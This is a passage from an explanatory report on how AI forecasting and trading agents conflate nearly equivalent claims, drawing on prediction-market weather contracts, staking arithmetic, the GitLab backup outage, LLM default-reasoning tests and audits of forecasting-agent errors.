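# How AI forecasters and agents confuse claims that almost always go together, and what they miss when the claims come apart

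## What it means to treat two nearly equivalent claims as one

Near-equivalent claims are true or false together in almost every case, but not in all. For example, "Tomorrow's high in New York will be 90°F or more" can be two claims, one about the thermometer in Central Park and one about the thermometer at LaGuardia Airport. On most days both readings lead to the same answer, but a person who has bet money or made a plan assuming they always do may lose a lot on a day when the answers differ.

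People make this mistake, and AI systems built on language models may make it too. These systems now forecast events, compare contracts between exchanges, trade, and carry out multi-step plans. They receive claims mostly as text, where near-equivalent claims can look almost identical. This raises the questions of whether the systems treat such claims as one, why they might, what harm it does, and whether training can prevent it.

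### YES-regions and divergence

Prediction markets have the most exact vocabulary for this problem. They are exchanges where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of 52 cents on a one-dollar contract therefore corresponds to a probability of roughly 52%. Every contract has resolution criteria, the written rules for determining whether it counts as Yes or No.

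Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, compare contracts by their YES-regions. A contract's YES-region is the set of possible outcomes in which it resolves Yes, where each outcome is described in enough detail to settle every contract being compared. Two contracts are equivalent if their YES-regions are the same. One is a subset of the other if its YES-region lies strictly inside the other's, as "Trump receives at least 300 Electoral College votes" lies inside "Trump wins the 2024 election". Gebele and Matthes label all remaining pairs "independent". That label is coarse for this report's purposes because it covers both unrelated contracts and contracts whose YES-regions overlap almost completely, with each containing a few outcomes that the other lacks.

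A divergence is a case where one of two nearly equivalent claims is true and the other is false. Claims A and B can diverge in two ways, A without B or B without A, and the divergence rate is the probability that either happens. In a subset pair, where one claim implies the other, only one of these is possible. Collapse means reasoning or betting as if the divergence rate were zero.

### The New York temperature contracts

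The exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket both list daily contracts on the highest temperature in New York City, but they use different weather stations, as Gebele and Matthes report in their study of matching contracts across exchanges. Under *NHIGH*, the terms Kalshi filed with its US regulator, its contract settles on the maximum temperature in the National Weather Service's Daily Climate Report for Central Park. Polymarket uses LaGuardia. Its rules for one day in August 2026, copied in Orrery's *Highest temperature in NYC on August 6?*, use a table of daily observations on the Weather Underground website, even if the summary figure on the same site differs.

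Each outcome here is a pair of numbers, the high at Central Park and the high at LaGuardia. Let A be "Central Park reaches 100°F" and B be "LaGuardia reaches 100°F". Most outcomes that make one claim true also make the other true, but either can be true without the other. According to the National Weather Service's *June 2025 Summary*, Central Park peaked at 99°F and LaGuardia at 101°F on 24 June 2025, so A was false and B was true. A contract on the range 98–99°F would have split the opposite way that day, resolving Yes for Central Park and No for LaGuardia.

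A two-degree gap between two stations can matter because the ranges on Kalshi's ladder of contracts are only two degrees wide. In *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, Crosier (2026) measured the typical error of the forecast implied by Kalshi's prices in seven cities. After the first hour of trading on the day before, that error was about 2.4°F, so the gap between stations can be nearly as large as the uncertainty people are betting on.

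The divergence rate also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 95°F, both contracts would have resolved Yes on that June day. Two "or more" contracts resolve differently only when the threshold is above the lower reading and no higher than the higher one. This is most likely when the forecast is close to the threshold and both contracts trade near 0.50. An average over all contracts would include many priced far from 0.50, which almost never diverge, so it would understate how often the close ones do.

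Different stations are only one source of divergence:

- Wording. Under Kalshi's filed terms, "greater than 56 degrees" excludes a reading of exactly 56. A contract on "greater than 90" is thus a strict subset of one on "90 or more", even at the same station.
- The clock. As Kalshi's *Weather Markets* explains, the climate reports keep standard time all year, so in summer the "day" runs from 1:00 AM to 12:59 AM.
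- Data processing. The brokerage Interactive Brokers traces discrepancies between three weather reports to the way each one processes readings from the same station.
- Interference. Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026) describes suspected tampering with a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris, a case now with police and prosecutors. Michigan Public (2026) adds that, by one analytics firm's account, no other station in the area recorded the temperature spike.

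Tampering complicates estimating a divergence rate from old weather data, because the chance of it presumably depends on how much money is staked on a station's readings.

Settlement rules also change. Crosier notes that Kalshi switched its settlement source from the National Weather Service to The Weather Company after 12 August 2026, although Kalshi's undated help page still lists the National Weather Service for daily highs. The example here uses the earlier terms.

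Two contracts can have a record of matching results without being equivalent. *Two Models of Event Finality* (Nechepurenko, 2026) points out that contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket can settle the same way and still promise different payments in situations that did not arise. Its proposed test for equivalence covers the proposition, the threshold and rounding, the time zone, the source, the treatment of corrected data, the cancellation rules, and the version of the rules in force. Both contracts must pay the same in every admissible situation, including those that did not occur.

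### A hedged bet on both contracts

Suppose, using invented prices, that YES on A costs 0.52 and NO on B costs 0.44. A NO contract pays 1 if the claim is false. A trader who buys both contracts pays 0.96, and the payout depends on which claims turn out to be true.

| Outcome | YES on A pays | NO on B pays | Pair pays | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.04 |
| Both false | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.04 |
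| Only A true | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.04 |
| Only B true | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.96 |

If A and B are equivalent, only the outcomes in the top two rows are possible, and the trader makes 0.04 either way. If they are only nearly equivalent, the expected payment is 1 + *a* − *b*, where *a* is the probability that only A is true and *b* is the probability that only B is true. The expected profit is then 0.04 + *a* − *b*.

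With *a* at zero and *b* at 5%, the expected payment is 0.95 and the cost is 0.96, so the trader has an expected loss of 0.01 instead of a sure gain of 0.04. In twenty such bets, the trader would on average win nineteen, for a total profit of 0.76, and lose 0.96 on the other. The bet breaks even at *b* = 4%. The direction of the divergence matters as much as its rate. If the 5% were the chance of "only A" instead, the same pair would have an expected profit of 0.09.

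The prices may already reflect this. If NO on B costs 0.44, then YES on B should cost about 0.56, which is 0.04 more than YES on A. The true probabilities of B and A differ by *b* − *a*, so fair prices would differ by 0.04 if "only B" were four percentage points more likely than "only A". An agent that treats the two claims as one will mistake that gap for a guaranteed profit.

Prediction markets can give nearly equivalent claims very different probabilities. In 2026, Interactive Brokers compared contracts on whether the year would set a global temperature record and found a probability of 36% on ForecastEx, 65% on Kalshi and 70% on Polymarket. It attributed part of the difference to the datasets used to settle the contracts, but did not say how much.

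A trader could also watch two months of perfect agreement and still know little about whether the bet is a good one. If *b* is 4%, the break-even rate, and days are independent, the chance of sixty days without a divergence is 0.96 to the sixtieth power, or about 9%. If *b* is 2%, the chance is about 30%.

### The size of the stake

Now suppose *b* is 2% and *a* is still zero. The pair costs 0.96 and pays 0.98 on average, so it is worth buying. An agent that assumes perfect agreement is right to buy the pair but misjudges how much to buy.

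The Kelly rule is a standard answer to that question. It picks the stake that maximises the long-run growth of the bettor's bankroll, which means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. Let *f* be the share of the bankroll spent on pairs. Money spent at 0.96 gains one twenty-fourth of itself if the claims agree and disappears if only B is true. The expected growth per bet is

(1 − *b*) × ln(1 + *f*/24) + *b* × ln(1 − *f*).

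Setting the derivative with respect to *f* to zero gives *f* = 1 − 25*b*, so each percentage point of probability on "only B" lowers the best stake by a quarter of the bankroll. The best stake is half the bankroll at 2% and zero at 4%. An agent that assumes 0% and cannot borrow stakes the whole bankroll.

That agent stakes everything, so it gains about 4% on each bet until the first divergence, when it loses its whole bankroll. Over a hundred such bets, the chance of at least one divergence is about 87%. An agent that stakes half its bankroll each time can expect long-run growth of about 0.6% per bet. Long-run growth is negative for stakes above roughly 80% of the bankroll, even though every pair still has a positive expected profit. An error of two percentage points is too small to change the decision to bet, but it is enough to ruin the agent by making it bet too much.

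### The same error in a plan

Planners can also treat two nearly equivalent claims as one. "The backup job reported success" and "the backup can be restored" almost always go together, but the first is much easier to check, so a planner who needs the second to be true will often check only the first.

A variant of this happened at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), an engineer who meant to clear a secondary database server cleared the primary one by mistake, deleting about 300 GB of data before stopping the process. The team then looked for the nightly backups and found an empty storage folder. The backup program was an older version than the database, so it had been stopping with an error. It was supposed to report errors by email, but the receiving server rejected the emails because they lacked a required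 form of authentication. The team had therefore received no failure notice, even though there were no nightly backups.

The temperature contracts settle every day, so a trader sees each divergence. At GitLab, nobody saw the divergence until someone needed the backup. Many nights without a failure email were no evidence that the backups worked, since the inbox would have looked the same if every backup had failed. The assumption also affected other decisions, much as it affects how much a trader stakes. GitLab had not turned on disk snapshots for its database servers because staff assumed the other backup procedures were sufficient. The company restored the database from a copy that an engineer had made for unrelated testing about six hours before the data loss, rather than from an automatic copy almost 24 hours old. It still lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

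That outage and the temperature contracts show what the error looks like and how it causes harm. But the outage did not involve a language model, and the contracts do not test one, so whether AI systems are prone to the error is a separate empirical question.

### Terms for judging forecasts

Much of the evidence on AI systems comes from studies that score forecasts, and these use a few standard terms. A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. A forecaster is coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability, regardless of which events happen. A forecaster who gives 60% to rain and 50% to no rain is incoherent, and is open to a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees them a loss if they bet at their stated probabilities. They would pay $0.60 for a ticket that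 pays $1 if it rains and $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't, and would lose $0.10 either way.

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The two scores treat false certainty very differently. Suppose a forecaster gives a 98% probability that two contracts will agree, and they don't. The Brier score is 0.96 and the log score is about −3.9. At 100%, the Brier score rises only to 1, while the log score falls to minus infinity. Researchers often avoid waiting for results by pastcasting, which means forecasting events that have already happened using only the information available beforehand.

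No study appears to measure collapse, or treating two nearly equivalent claims as one, in AI systems under a single name. The relevant work is spread across default reasoning, forecasting benchmarks, the matching of contracts between exchanges, coherence tests, and trading trials. It suggests three views of the problem. The first, which draws on research into generics (general statements such as "birds fly" that tolerate exceptions), is that models treat what is usually true as always true. The second is that agents answer a different question from the one asked, because they forecast the event that the question's title suggests and give too little attention to the resolution criteria. The third is that treating near-equivalents as equal is usually sound, because divergences are rare and looking for them takes time and money.

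## The view that models turn "usually" into "always"

The first view is that models reason badly from generics. "Central Park and LaGuardia contracts settle the same way" is a generic because it is true on most days but not all. A model that takes it to be true every day gives no probability to exceptions, so it treats the two claims as one before checking any prices.

### Rules that allow exceptions

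In logic, default reasoning means drawing a conclusion from a rule that allows exceptions. From "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", we can reasonably infer that Tweety flies. This conclusion is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn it, and we should withdraw it if we learn that Tweety is a penguin. A deductive conclusion, by contrast, still follows when premises are added, so no later fact about Tweety could undo a deduction from "All birds fly".

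Someone who mistakes a generic statement for a universal one will be too sure of the conclusion until an exception turns up, and will then discard the whole rule, because a single flightless bird refutes "All birds fly". A trader with this habit would treat the two weather stations as identical until the first day their readings differed, and as unrelated afterwards.

### A yes/no test of 28 models

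The most detailed evidence for the view comes from the philosophers Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025). In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they tested 28 models, none newer than 2024, on 20 patterns of default reasoning. Some patterns apply one rule to one individual, as with Tweety. Others add an exception, an irrelevant fact, or a conflicting rule. In the best-known conflict, Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, so it doesn't follow that he is a pacifist or that he isn't.

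Each pattern had twenty instances, plus twenty matching ones that used invented words such as "zarpies" so that models could not rely on what they knew about real animals. In the main test the models could answer only yes or no, so guessing would score about 50%. The answer key came from expert judgements in the logic literature, which ordinary people do not always share, so some answers marked wrong may be ones many people would give.

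On the 15 patterns that experts do not dispute, seven models scored above 90%, led by Claude 3 Opus at 96.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 96.0%. Eleven scored between 78% and 89%, seven were near chance, and three versions of Code Llama were far below chance.

These scores do not show that the models allowed for exceptions. Asked whether "David has a tail" is a reasonable inference from "Dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog", a model that reads the rule as "All dogs have a tail" will also answer yes, and will get full marks. Kirkpatrick and Sterken therefore put eight of the patterns in three versions:

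- The rule is a generic, and the question is whether the conclusion follows defeasibly. In most patterns the right answer is yes.
- The rule is a generic, and the question is whether the conclusion follows deductively. The right answer is no.
- The rule begins with "All", and the question is again whether the conclusion follows deductively. The right answer is yes.

Four of the eight patterns have no exception among their premises, so they are the cleanest test of this view. The table shows the share of "yes" answers, calculated from the published accuracies averaged over all 28 models.

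| Pattern | Generic, defeasible (should be yes) | Generic, deductive (should be no) | "All", deductive (should be yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have a tail; David is a dog; so David has a tail | 80.5% | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| Dogs have a tail; David has no tail; so David is not a dog | 80.3% | 65.5% | 69.3% |
| The first pattern with an irrelevant rule added | 73.0% | 69.9% | 65.4% |
| The first pattern with an irrelevant fact added | 75.8% | 68.8% | 67.7% |

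The middle column should be close to zero, but it nearly matches the column on its right, so on average the word "all" made almost no difference to the answers. This is the strongest result for the view.

The models may instead have missed the difference between "defeasibly" and "deductively", or they may just tend to say yes. The correlations across models do not show which explanation is right. In the first pattern, models that did better on the defeasible question tended to do worse at rejecting the deductive one (a correlation of −0.68). That would happen if models read generics as universals, but also if some models mostly said yes and others mostly said no. Kirkpatrick and Sterken acknowledge that a default to "yes" could explain some of the patterns.

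A habit of saying yes cannot fully explain the models' answers, because they usually dropped the rule when the premises included an explicit exception. In one pattern, the premises are that birds fly, Tweety is a bird, and Tweety does not fly. When asked whether it follows that Tweety flies, models correctly said no 87% of the time in the defeasible version and 90% in the deductive one.

The remaining three patterns are harder to interpret because they mention another individual that is, or may be, an exception. "All dogs have a tail" contradicts "Chuck is a dog with no tail", and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the answer key lists yes for the "all" version. A model may answer no only because it doesn't draw conclusions from contradictory premises.

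The test also doesn't show how a model would bet, because it only accepted yes or no. A model could answer that a conclusion "deductively follows" and still put its probability at 97%. The results depended on wording too. When Kirkpatrick and Sterken rephrased one pattern as an "if" question and asked whether the conclusion was "reasonable", the results had almost no correlation (−0.05) with those for the standard wording. The study is direct evidence of how models from 2023 and 2024 handled generics, but only indirect evidence about collapse.

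### What happened when the models explained themselves

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, lowered accuracy by an average of 11.14 points among the 18 models that had scored above 75%. If models overlooked exceptions because they answered too quickly, it should have raised accuracy instead. The effect varied widely across models, with a standard deviation of 15.74 points.

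| Model | Answer only | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 96.5% | 88.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 93.5% | 80.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 91.4% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 89.0% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 87.9% | 69.1% |
| Yi Chat 34B | 85.9% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 78.1% | 36.6% |

Three older open models, Yi Chat 34B and two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, account for more than half of the total loss. Without them the average drop is 5.6 points. Both versions of GPT-4o improved.

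The models' written explanations are better evidence than the averages. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the wrong answers of three models and found both of the errors that would result from reading "usually" as "always". In one example, GPT-4 took "Snerfs are happy" to mean that all Snerfs are happy, whatever else is true of them. In another, Gemini 1.5 Flash was given the premises that hummingbirds drink nectar, that Frank is a hummingbird who doesn't, and that Henry is a hummingbird. It did not infer that Henry drinks nectar, on the grounds that Frank contradicted the general statement. Other mistakes had different causes, such as relying too much on statistics or reaching a conclusion that contradicted the steps before it. The paper gives examples of these errors but doesn't count them, so it does not show how much of the drop came from reading generics as universals.

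In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) had earlier found models discarding rules in the same way. They took statements such as "Birds fly" that seven open models had accepted, added "Penguins don't fly", and asked again. Agreement fell significantly in every model, and on a set of abstract rules it fell to zero in four of them. But agreement also fell when the added sentence supported the rule ("Owls fly") or had nothing to do with it, so much of the effect may have come from being asked the same question twice. OpenHermes stayed above 85% agreement after unrelated sentences, yet on the abstract rules it still changed its answer after an exception, as would a reader who took the rules to mean "always". These models are now mainly of historical interest.

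### Degrees of likelihood

A forecaster has to judge how likely something is, which a yes/no test cannot measure. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) studies this skill with ProbCOPA, a dataset of 210 short inferences that are likely or unlikely but never certain. After a drought, for example, the crops may have died, or the water may have become contaminated. Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each conclusion was, from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each conclusion 30 times.

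People used the whole scale, while the models clustered towards the ends and rarely gave a middling score. GPT-5 showed this pattern less than the others. The models agreed with people most on conclusions that people found very likely or very unlikely. A new group of people rated 30 of the items and gave nearly the same averages (a correlation of 0.98), so the human ratings in the middle were not noise. Raising the models' reasoning effort on those 30 items never changed a median score by a statistically significant amount.

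This fits the idea that models push "fairly likely" towards "nearly certain". The implications for near-equivalent claims, which agree perhaps 95% or 99% of the time, are less clear, because those claims belong at the top of the scale, where the models matched people best. ProbCOPA also has no outcomes to score against, so it can't be used to tell whether a model's 97 and its 100 mean different things.

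Research on probability words points against the strongest form of the view. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the numbers that models attach to 17 phrases with answers from 123 people. GPT-4's medians matched the human ones for "highly likely" and "almost certain", but its median for "likely" was 15 points away. According to Kejriwal's article *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), a model might, for example, use a word to mean 80% when a human reader takes it to mean about 65%.

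Newer models give similar results. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on eleven expressions of probability. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and gave almost the same probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to rate the other expressions, including "unlikely", as more probable than people do. If they rounded "usually" up to "always", we would expect them to round "rarely" down to "never" too, and so to rate "unlikely" closer to zero than people do. Even if their forecasts go wrong, the models still distinguish "almost certain" from "certain".

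Models may still have trouble matching the word to the evidence. In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of measurements, such as twenty heights, and asked it to choose a phrase for how likely the next one was to fall in some range. GPT-4 did better than chance, but it often chose the same phrase even when the statistical evidence grew stronger.

### A regular pattern treated as a schedule

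For forecasting agents, generics take the form of track records. *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, an undated post from the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes failed forecasts by agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026 that newer models have since replaced. The forecasting questions come from a benchmark called BTF-2.

One forecasting question was whether the Council of the European Union would amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran at least once more between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The Council had amended them in February, April, July and September. The agent gave a probability of 95% in two separate runs. The Council did not amend them again until March 2026. The September amendment was a comprehensive overhaul tied to a legal deadline in mid-October, so the Council had little reason to make another that year.

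The agent's 95% forecast makes sense only if "every few months" was something like a timetable. The four amendments from February to September came about two and a third months apart on average. If they had arrived at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the question's two and a half months would have been roughly two in three. If they had followed a schedule of one every two to three months, the next would have been due between late November and late December, and the chance would have been close to 100%. The agent's Brier score on the question was 0.90, where 1 is the worst possible.

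The same agent gave an 85% chance that the official exchange rate of the Argentine peso would depreciate by at least 8% between 15 October and the end of the year. The peso had fallen 6.5% in five days, and the agent extended the trend. A midterm election was six days away and the incumbent was ahead, which would normally strengthen a currency. The peso rose by roughly 10% the day after the vote and ended the period down about 5%.

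In a third, milder case, the agent gave a 25% chance that New York's 2025 mayoral election would reach 1.3 million ballots, a total no mayoral election there had reached since 2001. Turnout was 2.2 million. The agent relied on the old pattern but still left a substantial probability for an exception.

These cases illustrate an error but don't show how common it is. FutureSearch picked them from failed forecasts, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is wrong about one in twenty events it rates at 95%. FutureSearch says this mistake turned up more often than its opposite, but gives no count. The questions also concern whether a trend will continue, rather than two contracts with slightly different resolution criteria. They still closely resemble collapse, because the agent's confidence in each case depended on a link that usually held.

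### Exceptions mentioned and then overridden

The main objection to this view is that the models often write down the exception they supposedly missed. In its notes on the sanctions case, the agent named the September package, identified the deadline behind it, and described the package as comprehensive, "potentially reducing the immediate need for further action". It then dismissed a No outcome because that would require an unusual pause that "contradicts established patterns". In the peso case, the agent listed the coming election and the incumbent's lead in its rationale.

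Opus 4.6 did something similar with price data on Brazilian hyperinflation from 1985 to 1989. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), a study of forecasts that get worse as models become more capable, reports the model's answer. The model wrote that prices could stabilise after a currency reform, then continued, "But following the trend", and produced median forecasts about seven million times higher than the outcome.

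Merrill and colleagues also tested whether four models could identify such episodes by prompting each to describe what had been happening to the economy in twelve periods of hyperinflation. The models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model, got all twelve right. The two misses both concerned Indonesia between 1993 and 1997, where the models accurately described the boom before the collapse. Yet the models' forecasts for hyperinflation were not well calibrated even when the prompt named the country and period.

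The probe is weaker evidence than the figure of 46 out of 48 suggests. Its questions covered only the crisis, so a model could answer them correctly without expecting the hyperinflation to end within the forecast period. Opus 4.6 also scores above the capability range of the four models probed, so it was probably not one of them. The probe and the Brazilian forecast therefore do not show that the same model knew a fact and neglected it. The sanctions case is better evidence of this, because the relevant fact and the confident forecast appear in one piece of reasoning.

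ProbCOPA suggests that models commonly consider alternative scenarios. Kamath and colleagues read 100 of the models' reasoning chains and found such scenarios in 90. After a flat bicycle tyre, for example, one model noted that the owner might pump it up, replace it, take it to a shop or leave it alone. Yet the models still rarely gave scores near the middle of the scale.

This evidence suggests that models see the gap between "usually" and "always" but give it too little weight. Suppose there was a 70% chance of no further amendment that year if the September package had met the need for action. That figure is invented, but modest given the circumstances. A forecast that leaves only 5% for No then allows at most about a 7% chance that the package had met the need, since 0.07 × 0.7 is about 0.05. The agent mentioned the exception, but nothing in its quoted reasoning justifies such a low chance.

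The yes/no results can be read the same way. Models reliably gave up a rule when the text stated that this particular bird did not fly. In the sanctions case, nothing stated that the rule had stopped applying, so the agent had to judge how likely that was. It used the rule as evidence that the exception would not occur. A model can pass every test with penguins and still make this mistake. With the temperature contracts, an agent making it would note that LaGuardia sometimes runs hotter than Central Park and then value the hedged pair at exactly one dollar.

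A model's mention of the exception in its written reasoning may be weak evidence that it took the exception into account. Kamath and colleagues caution that a written chain of reasoning does not always reflect what produced the answer. Forecasters commonly list a counterargument before giving a number, and a model may have learned to do the same without the counterargument affecting its forecast.

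To tell the two failures apart, a researcher could ask the agent how likely it was that the September package had removed the need for action, and how likely another amendment was if it had. Low answers would mean that the agent had considered the exception and misjudged it. Answers inconsistent with 95% would mean that it had left the exception out of its forecast. FutureSearch reports the aside and the final probability, but neither of these two estimates.

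## The view that agents answer a different question from the one asked

In the sanctions case, the agent considered the right event but misjudged it. The second view is that agents often analyse a different event from the one in the question. An agent replaces the written claim with a more familiar or more dramatic one, researches that claim well, and reports a probability that might be right for it. Weighing the evidence better would not correct this mistake, because the agent makes it before weighing any evidence.

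An agent can easily answer a different question from the one asked because a forecasting question's title leaves out most of the detail. The title is one line long, while FutureSearch says the resolution criteria in BTF-2, the benchmark behind most of the evidence here, typically run to several hundred words. News coverage probably adds to the problem, because journalists and analysts write more about invasions than about small raids, so an agent that searches a topic will mostly find material on the more dramatic events.

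### What the swap does to a forecast

Let Q be "the US carries out at least one strike inside the country" and D be "the US launches a major attack on the country". D implies Q, so this is a subset pair. If an agent works out the probability of D and reports it as the probability of Q, its answer will be too low by the probability of Q without D, which is the divergence rate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a major attack (D) has a 1% chance and a smaller strike alone has a 4% chance. Q, which is true in either case, then has a 5% chance, five times that of D. The two claims agree 96% of the time, but only because usually neither is true. When Q is true, D is false four times out of five. Two rare claims can therefore have a low divergence rate and still require very different forecasts. If the agent instead substitutes a claim broader than the one asked about, its forecast will be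 too high.

### The BTF-2 benchmark

Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, introduced BTF-2, a pastcasting benchmark of 1,417 yes/no questions about events between October and December 2025. Most of the questions concern regulation, US policy, economics, diplomacy and court cases. They come from a set of 1,499 in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, for which Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used web-research agents built on language models to write the questions and resolve them months later. Liptay and colleagues removed questions with mismatched dates, ambiguous criteria, doubtful resolutions or answers that a forecaster could already have known.

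Each question comes with an average of about 10,100 stored web pages, roughly 16 million in total. Agents search and read this frozen collection instead of the live web, so they cannot look up the outcome. Researchers can also rerun them under the same conditions. In the main comparison, every agent received the same short prompt, with no advice on forecasting. Each agent had up to ten rounds of searching and reading, and typically read 5 to 20 pages in full.

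| Agent | Questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,417 | 0.131 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,417 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,417 | 0.151 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 1,300 | 0.165 |

About 27.3% of the questions resolved Yes, so a forecaster who answered 27.3% every time would have scored roughly 0.198. Opus 4.6's lead over each of the others was statistically significant.

### An audit of 130 poor forecasts

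A forecaster can reason well and still score badly, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Liptay and colleagues therefore asked expert human forecasters to read the Opus 4.6 agent's work on 130 questions and look for errors that an expert would be unlikely to make. The researchers drew the questions from the agent's worst 5% or so by Brier score and its worst 5% or so relative to their own AI forecaster, which scored better (0.119 against the agent's 0.130 on 1,367 questions).

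The researchers used the better forecaster to limit hindsight bias. It did not know the outcomes, so any consideration it raised that the Opus 4.6 agent missed could be identified without hindsight. The researchers also reran the Opus 4.6 agent and kept only the errors it made both times.

This is a partial safeguard, because a ranking by relative score still depends on what happened. If two equally good forecasters give 20% and 40% to an event and it occurs, the one who said 40% ranks higher. The comparison shows that a better answer was possible with the information available, but not that every careful forecaster should have reached it.

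The experts judged most of the 130 forecasts to be of high quality and found significant errors in 24. They sorted the errors specific to forecasting into three types:

- The agent considered the most extreme version of an outcome, explained why it was unlikely, and then gave too little probability to milder versions too.
- The agent relied too strictly on past frequencies after something had disrupted the process behind them, as in the sanctions and peso cases.
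- The agent produced a very good forecast and then fell back to a more conservative one.

Only the extreme-version error is a clear case of substitution. The remaining errors were about politics, such as whether leaders would do what they had announced and what they stood to gain. FutureSearch's *Claude can miss the motives of politicians* describes one in which the agent was asked whether Brazil's lower house would approve a circular-economy bill. The agent understood the question and ran seventeen searches, but it did not consider that Brazil was about to host a UN climate summit and would want the bill passed first. It gave 30%, and the bill passed within two weeks. Liptay and colleagues describe errors about politics and institutions as the dominant ones but give no count for any type, so the number of substitutions among the 24 is unknown.

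### A strike, an inspection and a meeting

FutureSearch's May 2026 post *Agents sometimes catastrophize* gives three examples of the extreme-version error, all from Opus 4.6 agents. The table's second column follows the post's account of the agents' reasoning.

| Question as written | Question the agent analysed | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the US conduct at least one confirmed drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela between 15 October and 31 December 2025? | Will the US launch a serious military attack on Venezuela? | 15% | A drone hit an empty dock |
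| Will international inspectors carry out any safeguards inspection at any Iranian nuclear site except Bushehr in the last quarter of 2025? | Will Iran return to broad cooperation with the inspectors? | 7% | Inspectors visited undamaged sites in Tehran |
| Will Israel and Lebanon publicly announce the start of direct bilateral negotiations by 31 December 2025? | Will two states without diplomatic relations open formal peace talks? | 3% | Civilian representatives of both governments met under a US chair |

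All three questions resolved Yes, so the agents' Brier scores were 0.72, 0.86 and 0.94.

On Venezuela, the agent cited Russian-supplied air defences, Congress's war powers, regional opposition, and analysts' view that US troop levels were too low for a full-scale invasion. These are good reasons to doubt a large attack but have little bearing on whether one drone could hit one building. A small strike was also plausible, since the US had been attacking suspected drug boats in the region since September, according to The Intercept's *CIA Was Behind Venezuela Drone Strike, Source Says* (2025). The strike on 24 December hit a dock that US officials believed a gang was using, and nobody was there.

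Two details weaken this example. First, the agent did consider a covert CIA operation, but assumed it would not be a drone strike or airstrike. It had therefore thought about the milder end of the range and wrongly excluded it. Second, the question required a confirmed strike, which gave a careful forecaster some reason to lower the probability. A small covert strike may be more likely than an invasion, but the government is also less likely to admit to it. The public learned of this one from vague remarks by President Trump and then from anonymous officials, and Trump declined to say whether the CIA was responsible.

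The Iranian question was about inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agent built a detailed timeline of Iran's break with the IAEA after Israel and the US attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and concluded that diplomacy was moving "clearly away from cooperation". The main dispute was over the bombed enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, but an inspection at any undamaged site outside Bushehr was enough for Yes. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 12 November, lists thirteen undamaged facilities, ten of them outside Bushehr. By then inspectors had made seven visits to four facilities in Tehran. A week later the IAEA's director general told its board that inspectors had been to many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025).

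The same report also makes the 7% look more reasonable than FutureSearch suggests. According to the post, inspectors had been quietly visiting the undamaged sites outside Bushehr since late August, but the IAEA places the August inspections at Bushehr only. In September it notified Iran of eleven inspections at undamaged sites in Tehran and Isfahan, and Iran allowed only the one at the Tehran Research Reactor. Iran granted wider access after the agency complained in a letter on 6 October. Iran had therefore refused most of the inspections in the weeks before the forecast, and its foreign ministry did not confirm the visits until 10 November. Still, Iran had already let inspectors into one site outside Bushehr, and the question required only one such site.

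The agent's timeline noted that on 20 October Iran had declared its September agreement with the IAEA void. A reader would normally infer that the agreement had stopped operating. But the IAEA reported in November that it had received no official notice of this, and its inspectors were on their way to Isfahan with Iran's consent.

The Lebanese example is the least clear. The agent cited an article about a US envoy pushing Lebanon towards direct talks, which is roughly how the meeting came about, but dismissed that route because an earlier attempt had collapsed. The agent could equally have found the right answer and then rejected it as answered the wrong question. Many people would also not call the meeting "direct bilateral negotiations", because an American chaired it at a UN peacekeeping headquarters. The post doesn't give the question's full resolution criteria. If they explicitly allowed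 mediated meetings, the agent neglected them, but otherwise its narrower reading was defensible.

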